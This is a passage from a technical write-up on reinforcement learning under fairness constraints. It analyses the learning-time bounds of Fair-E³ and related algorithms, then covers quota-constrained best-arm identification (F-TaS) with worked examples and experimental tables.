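If the other branch pays, returning is worth $\gamma^{H+1}/(1-\gamma)$. Advancing first and returning one step later delays everything by one step and is worth $\gamma^{H+2}/(1-\gamma)$. Returning is therefore better by

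$$\frac{\gamma^{H+1}-\gamma^{H+2}}{1-\gamma} = \gamma^{H+1}.$$

If the learner's own branch pays, the end is $H-i$ steps away, and advancing is better by

$$\frac{\gamma^{H-i}-\gamma^{H+1}}{1-\gamma} \;\ge\; \gamma^{H-1}(1+\gamma) \;>\; \gamma^{H+1}.$$

If $\gamma^{H+1}$ exceeds $\alpha$, the rule applies in both cases. In one case the learner may not advance with higher probability than it returns, and in the other it may not return with higher probability than it advances. Until it sees an end, its observations are the same in both cases, so it must choose the two actions with equal probability. It may break the rule with probability $\delta$ in each case, so the two probabilities can differ in at most a fraction $2\delta$ of runs.

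The learner then has to make $H-1$ advances in a row by chance. Each attempt succeeds with probability $2^{-(H-1)}$ and takes just under three steps on average, counting the step out of the start state. The expected time to reach an end is

$$3\cdot 2^{H-1}-2\ \text{steps}.$$

At $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, the longest branches for which $\gamma^{H+1}$ exceeds $\alpha$ have 42 states, since $0.9^{43}$ is 0.0108 and $0.9^{44}$ is 0.0097. The MDP then has 85 states, and a fair learner needs about 6.6 trillion steps to reach an end. A learner that has a map and no fairness rule needs at most 85 steps to walk to one end and, if that end gives no reward, go back and walk to the other.

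Until it reaches an end, the learner is far from $\epsilon$-optimal. Within $2^H/8$ steps, it has at most a one in four chance of making the run of advances it needs to get there. In the example, the states it visits before then have, on average, only about 1 percent of the rewarding end's value. With a $\delta$ of 5 percent, the learner's average value therefore falls short of the optimal policy's by more than $0.6/(1-\gamma)$, so it cannot be $\epsilon$-optimal for any $\epsilon$ up to 0.3. Theorem 5 covers only much smaller values of $\epsilon$.

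Like the chain, the example needs a tiny chance that advancing at an end returns the learner to the start, so that a policy's long-run behaviour does not depend on where it begins. This slightly lowers the value of the end that gives reward, and hence the two differences, but they remain above $\alpha$ if the chance is small enough.

With $k > 2$ actions, one action in each branch state advances and the other $k-1$ return. The rule requires the learner to advance with probability exactly $1/k$, because every returning action is better than advancing in one case and worse in the other, so the waiting time is of order $k^H$.

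### Growth as the tolerance shrinks

The delay is longest when the branches are as long as the condition $\gamma^{H+1} > \alpha$ permits. Taking logarithms gives

$$H \approx \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{\ln(1/\gamma)} \approx \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{1-\gamma},$$

where the second step holds for $\gamma$ close to 1. Substituting this into $k^H$ gives a learning time of roughly

$$k^{\ln(1/\alpha)/(1-\gamma)} = \left(\frac{1}{\alpha}\right)^{\ln k/(1-\gamma)}.$$

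This is at least the rate in Theorem 5, because $\ln(1/\alpha)$ is more than 2 when $\alpha$ is below 1/8. Unlike the theorem, it includes the dependence on $\alpha$. For a fixed discount factor $\gamma$ and number of actions $k$, the time is a power of $1/\alpha$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the exponent is about 6.6 with two actions and about 10.4 with three. With two actions, halving $\alpha$ multiplies the time by nearly 100. Cutting $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 0.001 raises $H$ from 42 to 64 and multiplies the time by $2^{22}$, or about four million.

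The expected number of steps before a fair learner with two actions reaches an end is as follows:

| Tolerance $\alpha$ | $\gamma = 0.8$ | $\gamma = 0.9$ | $\gamma = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 766 ($H = 9$) | 1.6 million ($H = 20$) | 13 trillion ($H = 43$) |
| 0.01 | 786,000 ($H = 19$) | 6.6 trillion ($H = 42$) | $4.6\times10^{26}$ ($H = 88$) |
| 0.001 | 805 million ($H = 29$) | $2.8\times10^{19}$ ($H = 64$) | $1.6\times10^{40}$ ($H = 133$) |

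Moving across a row also makes the tolerance stricter relative to the highest possible value, $1/(1-\gamma)$, which rises from 5 to 20. But this explains only part of the increase, because $H$ still rises from 42 at $\gamma = 0.9$ to 75 at $\gamma = 0.95$ if $\alpha$ stays at a thousandth of the highest possible value.

Discounting also explains why the number of states does not appear in the rate. A distant reward changes the values of present actions only a little. Under exact fairness any difference in value counted, but here the rule no longer applies once the difference is below $\alpha$. With branches of 43 states instead of 42, at $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, advancing in the wrong branch loses only 0.0097 in value. A learner that knows it faces one of these two cases may therefore walk straight to an end in 43 steps.

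For the same reason, a small change in the tolerance can greatly change the learning time in a particular problem. On the branches with 42 states, raising $\alpha$ from 0.010 to 0.011 lets the learner stop choosing uniformly and cuts the time from 6.6 trillion steps to 42. The worst case over all problems improves much less, because on branches with 41 states the learner must still choose uniformly at $\alpha = 0.011$ and takes about 3.3 trillion steps.

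As on the 101-state chain, a firm that discounts future rewards loses little from these delays if it begins in the start state. At $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, the start is worth 0.12 under the best policy, compared with 10 for the paying end, so the firm loses at most 0.12 by choosing uniformly forever. At $\alpha = 0.001$, it loses at most 0.012. The waiting time grows as $\alpha$ shrinks, but the discounted reward the firm can lose falls roughly in proportion to $\alpha$, so the loss is large only by the long-run standard.

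The rate is also hard to reconcile with Jabbari and colleagues' guarantee for Fair-E³, which grows only as $1/\alpha^4$ when $\alpha$ is small. With two actions and $\gamma = 0.9$, the two-branch example already requires a higher power of $1/\alpha$. The conflict seems to arise because Fair-E³ estimates $Q^*$ from random trajectories whose length depends on $\epsilon$ but not on $\alpha$, so they can miss a distant reward that changes $Q^*$ by more than $\alpha$. The number of trajectories also grows as $k$ to the power of their length. At $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, that length is about 44 steps, but the stated guarantee has $1/(1-\gamma) = 10$ in that part of the exponent.

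## An algorithm that learns under the relaxed rule: Fair-E3

Jabbari and colleagues built Fair-E³ from E³. Kearns and Singh (2002) used E³ in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* to prove that learning without a fairness rule takes only polynomially many steps. E³ can break the relaxed rule when it picks an action because it has tried that action less often, or because the action leads to unexplored states. Fair-E³ avoids such choices, but it has to learn much more about each state before it can plan.

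### How E³ learns

E³, short for "Explicit Explore or Exploit", divides the states into known and unknown. In an unknown state, it takes the action it has tried least often there. A state becomes known once the learner has tried every action about

$$\left(\frac{nT^2}{\epsilon}\right)^4$$

times, leaving out constants and logarithms. Here $n$ is the number of states and $T$ is the horizon, the number of steps after which the remaining discounted reward is below $\epsilon$. By then, the learner has accurate estimates of the state's average reward and of where each action leads. For ten states, a discount factor of 0.9 and an $\epsilon$ of 0.1, the formula gives about $10^{21}$ tries. Kearns and Singh concede that their bounds are far too large to show that the algorithm is practical.

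In a known state, E³ plans with a model that keeps the known states and merges all the unknown ones into a single state with no reward and no exit. It computes an exploitation policy, which earns the most within the known states, and an exploration policy, which is the most likely to reach an unknown state within $T$ steps. If the optimal policy earns nearly all its reward in known states, the exploitation policy can match it. Otherwise, the optimal policy must leave the known states fairly often, so the exploration policy can too. Each successful exploration adds to the record of an unknown state, and only a limited number can occur before every state is known.

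By planning its exploration, E³ avoids the exponential delay of random exploration on a chain, as *Efficient Reinforcement Learning* notes.

The following invented MDP shows where E³ is unfair. It has a discount factor of 0.5 and two actions per state:

| State | Reward | First action leads to | Second action leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | B | D |
| B | 0.5 | C | A |
| C | 0.8 | A | A |
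| D | 0 | A | A |

The optimal policy cycles through A, B and C and earns 0.6 per step on average. In state A, $Q^*$ is 1.09 for moving to B and 0.77 for moving to D. In state B, $Q^*$ is 1.17 for moving to C and 1.04 for going back to A. With $\alpha = 0.3$, the learner must not favour D over B in state A, because the gap of 0.31 exceeds $\alpha$. In state B it may favour either action, because the gap is only 0.13.

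Suppose that A and B are known, and C and D are not. From A, E³'s exploration policy goes straight to D, the nearest unknown state, so it always picks an action that is worse by more than $\alpha$. E³ can make the same mistake while A is still unknown, because it moves to D with certainty if it has tried that move one time fewer than moving to B.

### Why optimistic methods conflict with fairness

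Later algorithms learn faster than E³, mostly by being optimistic about what they have not tried. One of them, R-MAX, by Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz, treats everything still unknown as if it gave the highest possible reward. *Reinforcement learning sample complexity analysis* describes R-MAX as optimising observed rewards plus uncertainty.

In the example, the highest possible value of a state is $1/(1-\gamma) = 2$. An optimistic learner in A would value a move to D at $0.5 + 0.5 \times 2 = 1.5$. It would value a move to B at 1.25, because C, the unknown state beyond B, is one step further away. It would always choose D, which the relaxed rule forbids. Jabbari and colleagues started from E³ partly because they expected such optimistic algorithms to be harder to adapt.

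The bandit experiments in *Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits* show the same contrast. The probability that a standard UCB rule picks an arm jumps between 0 and 1 wherever the estimated best arm changes, while the probability under the fair policy changes gradually.

Optimistic algorithms can work under fairness rules that add up violations over time instead of forbidding them at every step. *Fairness of Exposure in Stochastic Bandits* (2021) gives each arm a share of the choices that reflects its merit. Its optimistic algorithm, FairX-UCB, has a guarantee that limits the total deviation from these shares. *Fairness of Exposure in Online Restless Multi-armed Bandits* (2024) uses a similar cumulative measure for arms whose states change over time. Approximate-action fairness protects the people the learner serves first in a way that neither of these rules does.

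### The steps of Fair-E³

Fair-E³ keeps the division into known and unknown states but changes what the learner does in each:

1. In an unknown state, take a random trajectory of $H$ steps, choosing among all actions with equal probability at each step.
2. Declare a state known after enough trajectories have started there to estimate its reward, where its actions lead and the $Q^*$ of each action.
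3. In a known state, plan with the known states only, after removing every action that may be more than $\alpha$ worse than the best one in its state.
4. Compute the exploration policy and simulate it to estimate the probability that it reaches an unknown state within $2T^*$ steps. The number $T^*$ is the time the optimal policy needs to settle into its long-run pattern.
5. If this probability is at least of order $\epsilon/T^*$, follow the exploration policy. Otherwise follow the exploitation policy for $T^*$ steps.
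6. On reaching an unknown state, stop following the policy and return to step 1.

The exploitation policy is the best policy in an MDP where known states keep their rewards and the merged unknown state gives a reward of 0. The exploration policy is the best policy in a second MDP, where the merged state gives a reward of 1 and the known states give 0. If the learner does not know $T^*$, it can run the algorithm with $T^* = 1, 2, 3$ and so on, and the learning time stays polynomial in $T^*$.

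The trajectory length is

$$H = \frac{\ln(\epsilon(1-\gamma))}{\ln\gamma},$$

which ensures that rewards after the last step can add at most $\epsilon$ to the discounted total.

### A stronger test for known states

E³ can plan around unknown states because it only needs estimates of each action's immediate effects. Fair-E³ also needs estimates of $Q^*$, which depends on everything that can follow an action, including what happens in unknown states. It is not allowed to steer towards those states, so it relies on random trajectories that happen to pass through them.

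The method comes from *Approximate Planning in Large POMDPs via Reusable Trajectories* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 1999). To estimate a policy's value, the learner selects the random trajectories in which every action matches the policy's choice. These trajectories have the same distribution as those the policy would generate, so their average reward estimates its value. With $k$ actions, a random trajectory of $H$ steps matches a given deterministic policy with probability $1/k^H$. The learner can reuse the same trajectories for every policy, so the number it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of policies. An MDP with $n$ states and $k$ actions has $k^n$ deterministic policies, so this logarithm is $n\ln k$.

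The test for a known state requires $k\max\{m_1, m_2\}$ trajectories, where, up to constants,

$$m_1 = \frac{k^{H+3}\,n}{(1-\gamma)^2\alpha^2}\ln\frac{k}{\delta}, \qquad m_2 = \frac{n^4H^8}{\min\{\epsilon,\alpha\}^4}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}.$$

The number $m_1$ is what the learner needs to estimate $Q^*$, and $m_2$ is the E³ threshold with $\epsilon$ replaced by the smaller of $\epsilon$ and $\alpha$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, $m_1$ is about $10^{19}$ and $m_2$ about $10^{21}$ for ten states, two actions, $\gamma = 0.9$ and both tolerances at 0.1. The additional test for $Q^*$ is therefore not the bottleneck in this case. It becomes the bottleneck with three actions, because $m_1$ rises to about $3\times10^{27}$ and $m_2$ stays the same.

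RL Theory, a set of lecture notes, shows that a learner that collects its data in a fixed way needs at least on the order of $k^{\min(n,H)}$ samples to find a near-optimal policy. A learner that can adjust its behaviour as it goes avoids this exponential requirement. The bound leaves room for improvement when there are few states. With ten states and two actions, it is only about a thousand samples, far below $2^{44}$, which is about 18 trillion.

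### Removing actions without losing the optimal policy

For any MDP $M$, Jabbari and colleagues define the $\alpha$-restricted MDP $M^\alpha$, which keeps an action in a state $s$ only if

$$Q^*(s,a) \ge \max_{a'} Q^*(s,a') - \alpha.$$

Every policy in $M^\alpha$ satisfies the relaxed rule. To violate the rule, the learner would have to choose, with positive probability, an action that is worse than another by more than $\alpha$, and $M^\alpha$ contains no such action. The optimal policy is still available because it uses only the best actions.

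The learner has only estimates of $Q^*$, so it needs a margin for error. If each estimate is within $\alpha/4$ of the true value, it can keep the actions whose estimates are within $\alpha/2$ of the highest estimate in the state. This rule always keeps the best action and removes every action that is worse by more than $\alpha$.

The restriction must use $Q^*$ values from the original MDP. In the exploration MDP, only the merged unknown state gives a reward, so moving to D would be the best action in A. A restriction based on the exploration MDP's values would therefore keep the move that the fairness constraint rules out.

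Fair-E³ therefore takes only fair steps as long as its estimates are accurate. On random trajectories it treats all actions alike, and its exploration and exploitation policies never use an action more than $\alpha$ worse than the best. Jabbari and colleagues divide the permitted failure probability $\delta$ equally among four errors: poor estimates of an action's immediate effects, poor estimates of $Q^*$, too few successful explorations, and inaccurate values in the planning model.

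### One cycle in the four-state example

Let $\epsilon$ be 1/16 in the four-state MDP, so trajectories have five steps and a given policy matches one trajectory in 32. A and B are known, and the learner is in A.

The learner first removes the move from A to D and keeps both actions in B. Within the known states, it can earn at most 0.5 per step, by alternating between A and B. The exploration policy moves from A to B and then to C, so it is certain to reach an unknown state in two steps. That probability is well above the threshold, so the learner follows the exploration policy.

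In C, the learner starts a random trajectory, which might lead through A, D, A and B and end in A. This path includes D, but the learner chose between B and D with equal probability, so it did not favour the worse action. Back in A, the learner plans again and returns to C. It repeats this until enough trajectories have started in C to make C known.

If D is still unknown at that point, the exploration policy can no longer reach an unknown state, because the learner has removed the only action that leads there. The learner therefore switches to exploitation, finds the cycle through A, B and C, and earns 0.6 per step from then on. It never needs to plan a visit to D, because its estimate of $Q^*$ in A already accounts for what D offers.

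### Why the restriction does not trap the learner

Removing actions could in principle cut the learner off from states it needs to visit. The explore-or-exploit lemma of Jabbari and colleagues rules this out. For any known state, any number of steps $T$ and any $\beta$ between 0 and 1, at least one of the following exists in the restricted MDP:

- an exploitation policy whose average value over $T$ steps is within $\beta$ of the best possible
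- an exploration policy that reaches an unknown state within $2T$ steps with a probability of at least $\beta/T$.

To see why, suppose the learner follows the optimal policy of the full MDP, but we count only the value of paths that stay in known states. If this loses at most $\beta$ on average, the optimal policy can serve as the exploitation policy. If it loses more, the lost value must come from paths that enter unknown states. No path of $T$ steps is worth more than $T$, so the optimal policy must take such paths with probability at least $\beta/T$. The learner has kept all of the optimal policy's actions, so it can find an exploration policy that reaches unknown states at least as often.

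The lemma thus guarantees access only to states that matter for the optimal policy. In the example, the learner loses its planned route to D but keeps its route to C.

### What Theorem 6 guarantees

Theorem 6 of Jabbari and colleagues states that Fair-E³ satisfies approximate-action fairness and becomes $\epsilon$-optimal after

$$\tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{k^{5+1/(1-\gamma)}\;n^5\;T^*}{\epsilon^2\,(1-\gamma)^{12}\,\min\{\alpha,\epsilon\}^4}\right)$$

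steps, where $\tilde{O}$ leaves out constants and powers of logarithms. The factors come from different parts of the algorithm:

| Factor | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| $n^5$ | Up to $n$ states have to become known, and $m_2$ grows as $n^4$ |
| $k^{5+1/(1-\gamma)}$ | Few random trajectories match any given policy |
| $1/\min\{\alpha,\epsilon\}^4$ | The estimates of rewards and transitions have to be accurate |
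| $T^*$ | Each attempt at exploration takes up to $2T^*$ steps |
| $1/\epsilon^2$ | Many attempts at exploration fail, and the learner then has to make up for its poor early average |
| $1/(1-\gamma)^{12}$ | Mostly the factor $H^8$ in $m_2$ |

The fairness tolerance $\alpha$ affects the stated bound through the accuracy of the estimates. If $\alpha$ is larger than $\epsilon$, the bound does not depend on it, because near-optimality already requires estimates at least as accurate as $\alpha$ does. If $\alpha$ is smaller than $\epsilon$, halving it multiplies the bound by 16. The estimates of $Q^*$ contribute only $1/\alpha^2$ in $m_1$, so the factor of $1/\alpha^4$ comes from $m_2$.

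The printed proof does not quite justify the single factor of $T^*$ in the stated bound. It allows for about $T^*/\epsilon$ attempts at exploration before each success, and each attempt takes up to $2T^*$ steps, which would give a factor of $(T^*)^2$. But a path's discounted value is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, however long the path is. Using this limit in the lemma instead of $T$ raises the chance of success to about $\epsilon(1-\gamma)$ per attempt. This restores the single factor of $T^*$ but adds one more power of $1/(1-\gamma)$. The stated bound allows for the extra power, since the steps above account for only about nine of its twelve.

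Part of the dependence on $k$ is also avoidable. The $k^{H+3}$ in $m_1$ generalises a factor of $2^{H+3}$ that Kearns and colleagues derived for two actions. Only the $2^H$ reflects the number of actions. The remaining $2^3$ is a constant from a standard probability bound, so it need not become $k^3$. Jabbari and colleagues did not try to optimise their bound. For ten states, two actions, $\gamma = 0.9$ and both tolerances at 0.1, their bound is about $3\times10^{27}$ times $T^*$, again without constants and logarithms.

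### The exponent is too small

The stated bound has $1/(1-\gamma)$ in the exponent of $k$, but the test for a known state has $H$ there. With two actions, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, this term gives a factor of $2^{10}$ in the bound and $2^{44}$ in the test, so the test's factor is about 17 billion times as large.

For $\gamma$ close to 1, the trajectory length is approximately

$$H \approx \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\ln\frac{1}{\epsilon(1-\gamma)}.$$

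The theorem drops the logarithm, which would be harmless if it only multiplied the bound. But it is part of an exponent, and

$$k^H = \left(\frac{1}{\epsilon(1-\gamma)}\right)^{\ln k/\ln(1/\gamma)}.$$

At $\gamma = 0.9$ with two actions, this grows as $1/\epsilon^{6.6}$.

Other parts of the stated bound are sometimes loose enough to make up for the missing factor, as with ten states and two actions, where $m_2$ is larger than $m_1$ anyway. With ten actions and the same tolerances, however, the definition of a known state implies about $10^{18}$ times as many steps as the theorem's bound. The bound also fails for two actions if $\epsilon$ is small enough. For a fixed discount factor and number of actions, learning time is still polynomial in the number of states and in $1/\epsilon$, but with a higher power of $1/\epsilon$ than the theorem gives.

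The conflict with the two-branch example arises separately, because $H$ does not depend on $\alpha$. The trajectories miss distant rewards, and when $\alpha$ is smaller than $\epsilon$, this can lead the learner to remove the best action or keep one that the rule forbids it to favour.

Longer trajectories appear to solve this problem. The learner could replace $\epsilon$ by a fraction of $\alpha$ in the formula for $H$ whenever that is smaller. At $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, trajectories would need at least 66 steps instead of 44. With two actions, the learner would therefore need at least four million times as many trajectories. Their number would grow as about $1/\alpha^{8.6}$, where 6.6 of the exponent comes from their length and 2 from the accuracy of the estimates. The two-branch example shows that every algorithm needs at least about $1/\alpha^{6.6}$ steps, so the repaired algorithm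 would be within a factor of about $1/\alpha^2$ of the best possible, leaving aside $T^*$.

### Is there a fairness rule with polynomial learning time?

Jabbari and colleagues leave open whether any meaningful definition of fairness allows a learner to become near-optimal in time polynomial in all parameters, including $1/(1-\gamma)$. The matching lower bound rules out approximate-action fairness. No later algorithm appears to have achieved such a polynomial learning time under another rule that compares actions by $Q^*$ at every step. The later polynomial guarantees apply to rules about outcomes.

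*Achieving Fairness in Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes Using Reinforcement Learning* (2023), for example, seeks a fair distribution of total reward among $N$ agents. Its optimistic algorithm has regret of order $C_FH^2N^2S\sqrt{AK}$ over $K$ episodes, up to logarithms, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $C_F$ depends on the measure of fairness. The average loss therefore falls to $\epsilon$ after about

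$$\frac{C_F^2H^4N^4S^2A}{\epsilon^2}\ \text{episodes}.$$

Doubling the length of an episode multiplies this by 16, whereas it would square a factor such as $k^H$. The algorithm can use optimism because its fairness measure depends on what each agent receives in total and does not restrict individual actions.

E⁴ ("Equitable Explicit Explore Exploit") is a more direct successor to E³. Cousins, Asadi and colleagues (2024) designed it in *On Welfare-Centric Fair Reinforcement Learning* for decisions that give each of several groups a separate reward. A welfare function combines the groups' values into one number, such as the value of the worst-off group. At every step, the learner either takes an exploration action or proposes a policy as ready for use. With high probability, every policy it proposes must have welfare within $\epsilon$ of the best possible.

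For a welfare function that changes no faster than the groups' values, the number of exploration actions is at most of order

$$n^2k\left(\frac{H}{\epsilon(1-\gamma)}\right)^3,$$

up to logarithms, with the same $H$ as in Fair-E³. This is polynomial in every parameter. For ten states, two actions, $\gamma = 0.9$ and a tolerance of 0.1, it is about 17 trillion.

E⁴ avoids the exponential cost because its fairness standard applies only to the policies it proposes. While exploring, it may take the least-tried action or go straight to an unknown state, as E³ does. Cousins and colleagues acknowledge that a learner with no prior knowledge will probably take many suboptimal actions. This standard does not protect the people affected by those actions, a situation Jabbari and colleagues wanted to prevent. *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* offers protection from the start by combining optimism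 about rewards with pessimism about fairness violations, but its constraint compares groups instead of individual actions.

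## Guaranteeing every option a minimum share of trials

A quota is simpler than a rule that compares $Q^*$ values. It reserves a minimum share of the trials for each arm, regardless of the arm's value. Suppose a lender runs a pilot with ten groups of borrowers and has to make at least a set percentage of its loans to each group. It must then name the group with the highest average payoff and be right with probability at least $1-\delta$. Statisticians call this task best-arm identification. The goal is to use as few trials as possible, so a loan to a weak group is a drawback only because it lengthens the pilot.

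Russo and Vannella write $p_a$ for the quota of arm $a$ and $p_{\text{sum}}$ for the total of all quotas. If $N_a$ is the number of trials of arm $a$ and $\tau$ the length of the experiment, a fair learner must satisfy

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[N_a]}{\mathbb{E}[\tau]} \ge p_a \quad\text{for every arm } a.$$

Some arms may have a quota of zero.

### The best split of trials

The length of the experiment depends on how the learner splits its trials among the arms. Let $w_a$ be the share that goes to arm $a$ and $\Delta_a$ the gap between its average and that of the best arm, $a^*$. Payoffs follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. After $t$ trials, the estimated gap has a variance of $(1/w_a + 1/w_{a^*})/t$, so ruling out that arm $a$ is the best takes a number of trials proportional to $(1/w_a + 1/w_{a^*})/\Delta_a^2$. The learner has to rule out every arm except the best, and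 the hardest comparison determines how long this takes. Russo and Vannella's characteristic time is the value of that comparison under the best split the quotas allow:

$$T_p^* = \min_{w:\,w_a \ge p_a}\;\max_{a\neq a^*}\;\frac{2}{\Delta_a^2}\left(\frac{1}{w_a}+\frac{1}{w_{a^*}}\right).$$

Every learner that meets the quotas and errs with probability at most $\delta$ needs at least $T_p^*\ln(1/(2.4\delta))$ trials on average. The theorem as printed has twice this constant, but its proof gives $T_p^*$.

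The idea comes from *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence* (Garivier and Kaufmann, 2016), which solved the problem without quotas. The paper compares the true problem with rival versions in which a different arm is best. A reliable learner must answer each rival version differently from the true problem, so it needs enough data to tell them apart. The split of trials determines how quickly evidence against each rival version builds up, and the best split maximizes the slowest of these rates.

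This split can be very uneven. With ten arms whose averages are evenly spaced, the best arm and the runner-up receive 44 and 43 percent of the trials, and the worst arm receives 0.3 percent. A lender who followed this split would make almost no loans to the weaker groups, which quotas are meant to prevent.

Quotas limit how the learner can split its trials among the arms. If the best split without quotas already meets them, they don't lengthen the experiment. Otherwise, as Russo and Vannella prove, every arm whose quota exceeds its share in that split gets exactly its quota, and the learner divides the remaining trials among the other arms. Raising a quota can only remove possible splits, so it never shortens the experiment.

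### What quotas cost

With two arms, learning is fastest when each arm gets half the trials. A quota of $p > 1/2$ for one arm multiplies the learning time by $1/(4p(1-p))$, which is about 2.8 for a quota of 90 percent and 25 for a quota of 99 percent.

The case of $K$ arms also has an exact formula if every other arm trails the best by the same gap. Without quotas, the learner minimises $1/w + 1/w_{a^*}$, where $w$ is each other arm's share of trials and all shares sum to 1. The best arm should then get $\sqrt{K-1}$ times as many trials as each other arm, and the minimum is $(1+\sqrt{K-1})^2$. For ten arms, the best arm gets a quarter of the trials, each other arm gets a twelfth, and the minimum is 16.

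Now suppose that a regulator sets quotas for nine established groups but none for a new group, which happens to be the best. If each quota is at least a twelfth, the new group gets only the trials that are left over, a share of $1-p_{\text{sum}}$. The time grows by the factor

$$\frac{T_p^*}{T^*} = \frac{1/p_{\min} + 1/(1-p_{\text{sum}})}{(1+\sqrt{K-1})^2},$$

where $T^*$ is the characteristic time without quotas and $p_{\min}$ is the smallest quota above zero. The following numbers of trials come from the lower bound, for a gap of half a standard deviation and a $\delta$ of 5 percent:

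| Quota of each other arm | Share of the best arm | Time multiplied by | Trials in total | Trials of the best arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.083 | 0.25 | 1 | 271 | 68 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.25 | 339 | 34 |
| 0.11 | 0.01 | 6.8 | 1,850 | 19 |
| 0.111 | 0.001 | 63 | 17,100 | 17 |

The last column explains the steep rise. Even a lender who knew the other nine averages exactly would need to make about 17 loans to the new group ($2\ln(1/(2.4\delta))/\Delta^2$) to be confident that it is better. If only one loan in a thousand goes to that group, the lender must make about 17,000 loans in total to reach 17. Each established group receives about 1,900 of these, far more than the comparison requires. At a quota of exactly 1/9, the new group gets no loans, so the lender can never identify it as the best.

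The slowdown is much smaller if the best arm has the same quota as the others. Ten equal quotas can be at most 0.10 each, so with equal gaps they multiply the time by at most 1.25, and the factor stays below 2 for any number of arms. Unequal gaps raise the factor, because an equal split wastes trials on arms that are clearly worse. But if every arm has a quota of at least $p_{\min}$, the factor cannot exceed $1/(2p_{\min})$. Without quotas, the characteristic time is at least $8/\Delta_{\min}^2$, because distinguishing the best arm from its closest rival takes that long even if the two share all the trials equally. With quotas, it is at most $4/(p_{\min}\Delta_{\min}^2)$, and the ratio of these bounds gives the limit. For ten arms with quotas of 0.10, the limit is 5.

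A quota for the best arm can also slow learning if it is too high. In the example with equal gaps, guaranteeing that arm 90 percent of the trials multiplies the learning time by 5.7, because the other nine arms get too few trials.

Russo and Vannella's general bound on the increase is of order $\min\{1/(1-p_{\text{sum}}),\, 1/(Kp_{\min})\}$. They derive it from a simple split that gives each arm its quota and divides the remaining trials equally. The order notation omits a factor of $(\Delta_{\max}/\Delta_{\min})^2$, the squared ratio of the largest gap to the smallest. The second term applies only when the best arm has its own quota. In the last row of the table, the best arm has no quota, and the second term is 0.9 while the true factor is 63. The first term is 1,000, which is a valid bound but far too high.

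### The F-TaS algorithm

A learner cannot compute the best split in advance, because the split depends on the gaps it is trying to estimate. Garivier and Kaufmann's algorithm, Track-and-Stop (TaS), therefore computes the best split for its current estimates and keeps adjusting its trials to match. Russo and Vannella's version, F-TaS, does the same within the quotas. In each round it takes these steps:

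1. Compute the best split that meets the quotas, treating the current estimates as correct.
2. Mix in a small amount of a fixed split that also meets the quotas and gives every arm some trials.
3. Pick an arm at random with the resulting probabilities, observe the payoff and update the estimates.
4. For each arm other than the current leader, divide the squared estimated gap by $2(1/N_a + 1/N_{\text{leader}})$. Stop if the smallest result exceeds a threshold of about $\ln((1+\ln t)/\delta)$, and name the leader as the best arm.

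The second step keeps the learner from abandoning an arm because of a few unlucky early payoffs. Its weight in round $t$ is $1/(2\sqrt{t})$, so it soon has little effect. In every round, the learner picks each arm with a probability at least equal to that arm's quota, so it meets the quotas in expectation from the start. As $\delta$ approaches zero, the average number of trials approaches $T_p^*\ln(1/\delta)$, and by the lower bound no fair algorithm can do better in that limit.

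Quotas may also depend on the unknown averages, for example if each arm's share must be proportional to its average payoff. The learner then has to estimate the quotas too, and F-TaS guarantees that they are met only as $\delta$ approaches zero.

Russo and Vannella tested the algorithm on ten arms with averages evenly spaced from 0 to 4 and quotas that added up to 90 percent of the trials. In one version, the quotas were close to the best split, which helped the comparison. In the other, they were almost the reverse, with the largest quotas for the arms that mattered least. They also tested it on a simulated mobile network in which a base station serves one of ten users in each time slot. Each quota guarantees a user a minimum share of the slots, and the learner looks for the user with the highest average data rate.

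The table gives the average number of trials over 100 runs with $\delta = 0.01$. The numbers in brackets give the largest shortfall of any arm from its quota at the end, in percentage points. Uniform Fair gives each arm its quota and divides the remaining trials equally.

| Algorithm | Ten arms, helpful quotas | Ten arms, unhelpful quotas | Network, helpful quotas | Network, unhelpful quotas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
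| F-TaS | 391 (1.5) | 1,522 (1.3) | 285 (2.4) | 696 (1.8) |
| TaS, no quotas | 436 (4.1) | 436 (19.3) | 208 (5.7) | 208 (11.1) |
| Uniform Fair | 476 (1.8) | 2,504 (0.3) | 324 (1.9) | 1,072 (0.7) |

With unhelpful quotas, F-TaS took 3.5 times as many trials as TaS in the first test and 3.3 times as many in the network. Uniform Fair needed 65 and 54 percent more trials than F-TaS, respectively. F-TaS missed some quotas slightly, because the rule applies to expected numbers and individual runs vary. F-TaS had a larger advantage over Uniform Fair when the quotas depended on the averages. In a test with 15 arms and quotas proportional to each arm's gap, F-TaS needed 1,559 trials and Uniform Fair needed 7,667.

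The formula for $T_p^*$ predicts the results of the first test well. It gives about 223 with the unhelpful quotas and 46 without quotas. With these quotas, each tenfold reduction in $\delta$ should therefore add $223\ln 10$, or about 514, trials. F-TaS needed 587 more trials when $\delta$ fell from 0.1 to 0.01 and another 518 when it fell from 0.01 to 0.001. TaS was further from its own limit of 107, needing 177 and 192 more trials for the same reductions. The quotas therefore multiplied the number of trials by 3.2 to 3.6 in the test, while the formula gives a factor of 4.8.

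Helpful quotas seemed to speed up learning in this test. With $\delta = 0.001$, F-TaS needed 508 trials and TaS needed 628. This is consistent with the theory, because TaS is optimal only as $\delta$ approaches zero. The quotas probably compensated for poor early estimates by keeping enough trials on the leading arms. In the network, even helpful quotas increased the number of trials by 37 percent.

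### Quotas within subgroups

The best treatment may differ between subgroups of people, so *Fairness-Aware Design for Contextual Experiments* guarantees every treatment a minimum share of the trials within each subgroup. The smallest of these shares is $q_{\min}$. People arrive one at a time and belong to subgroup $x$ with probability $r_x$. The experimenter chooses a treatment for each person and, at the end, names the best treatment for each subgroup.

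The lower bound on the average number of trials is

$$\mathbb{E}[\tau] \ge \frac{\ln(1/(4\delta))}{R_q}, \qquad R_q = \sum_x r_x R_q(x),$$

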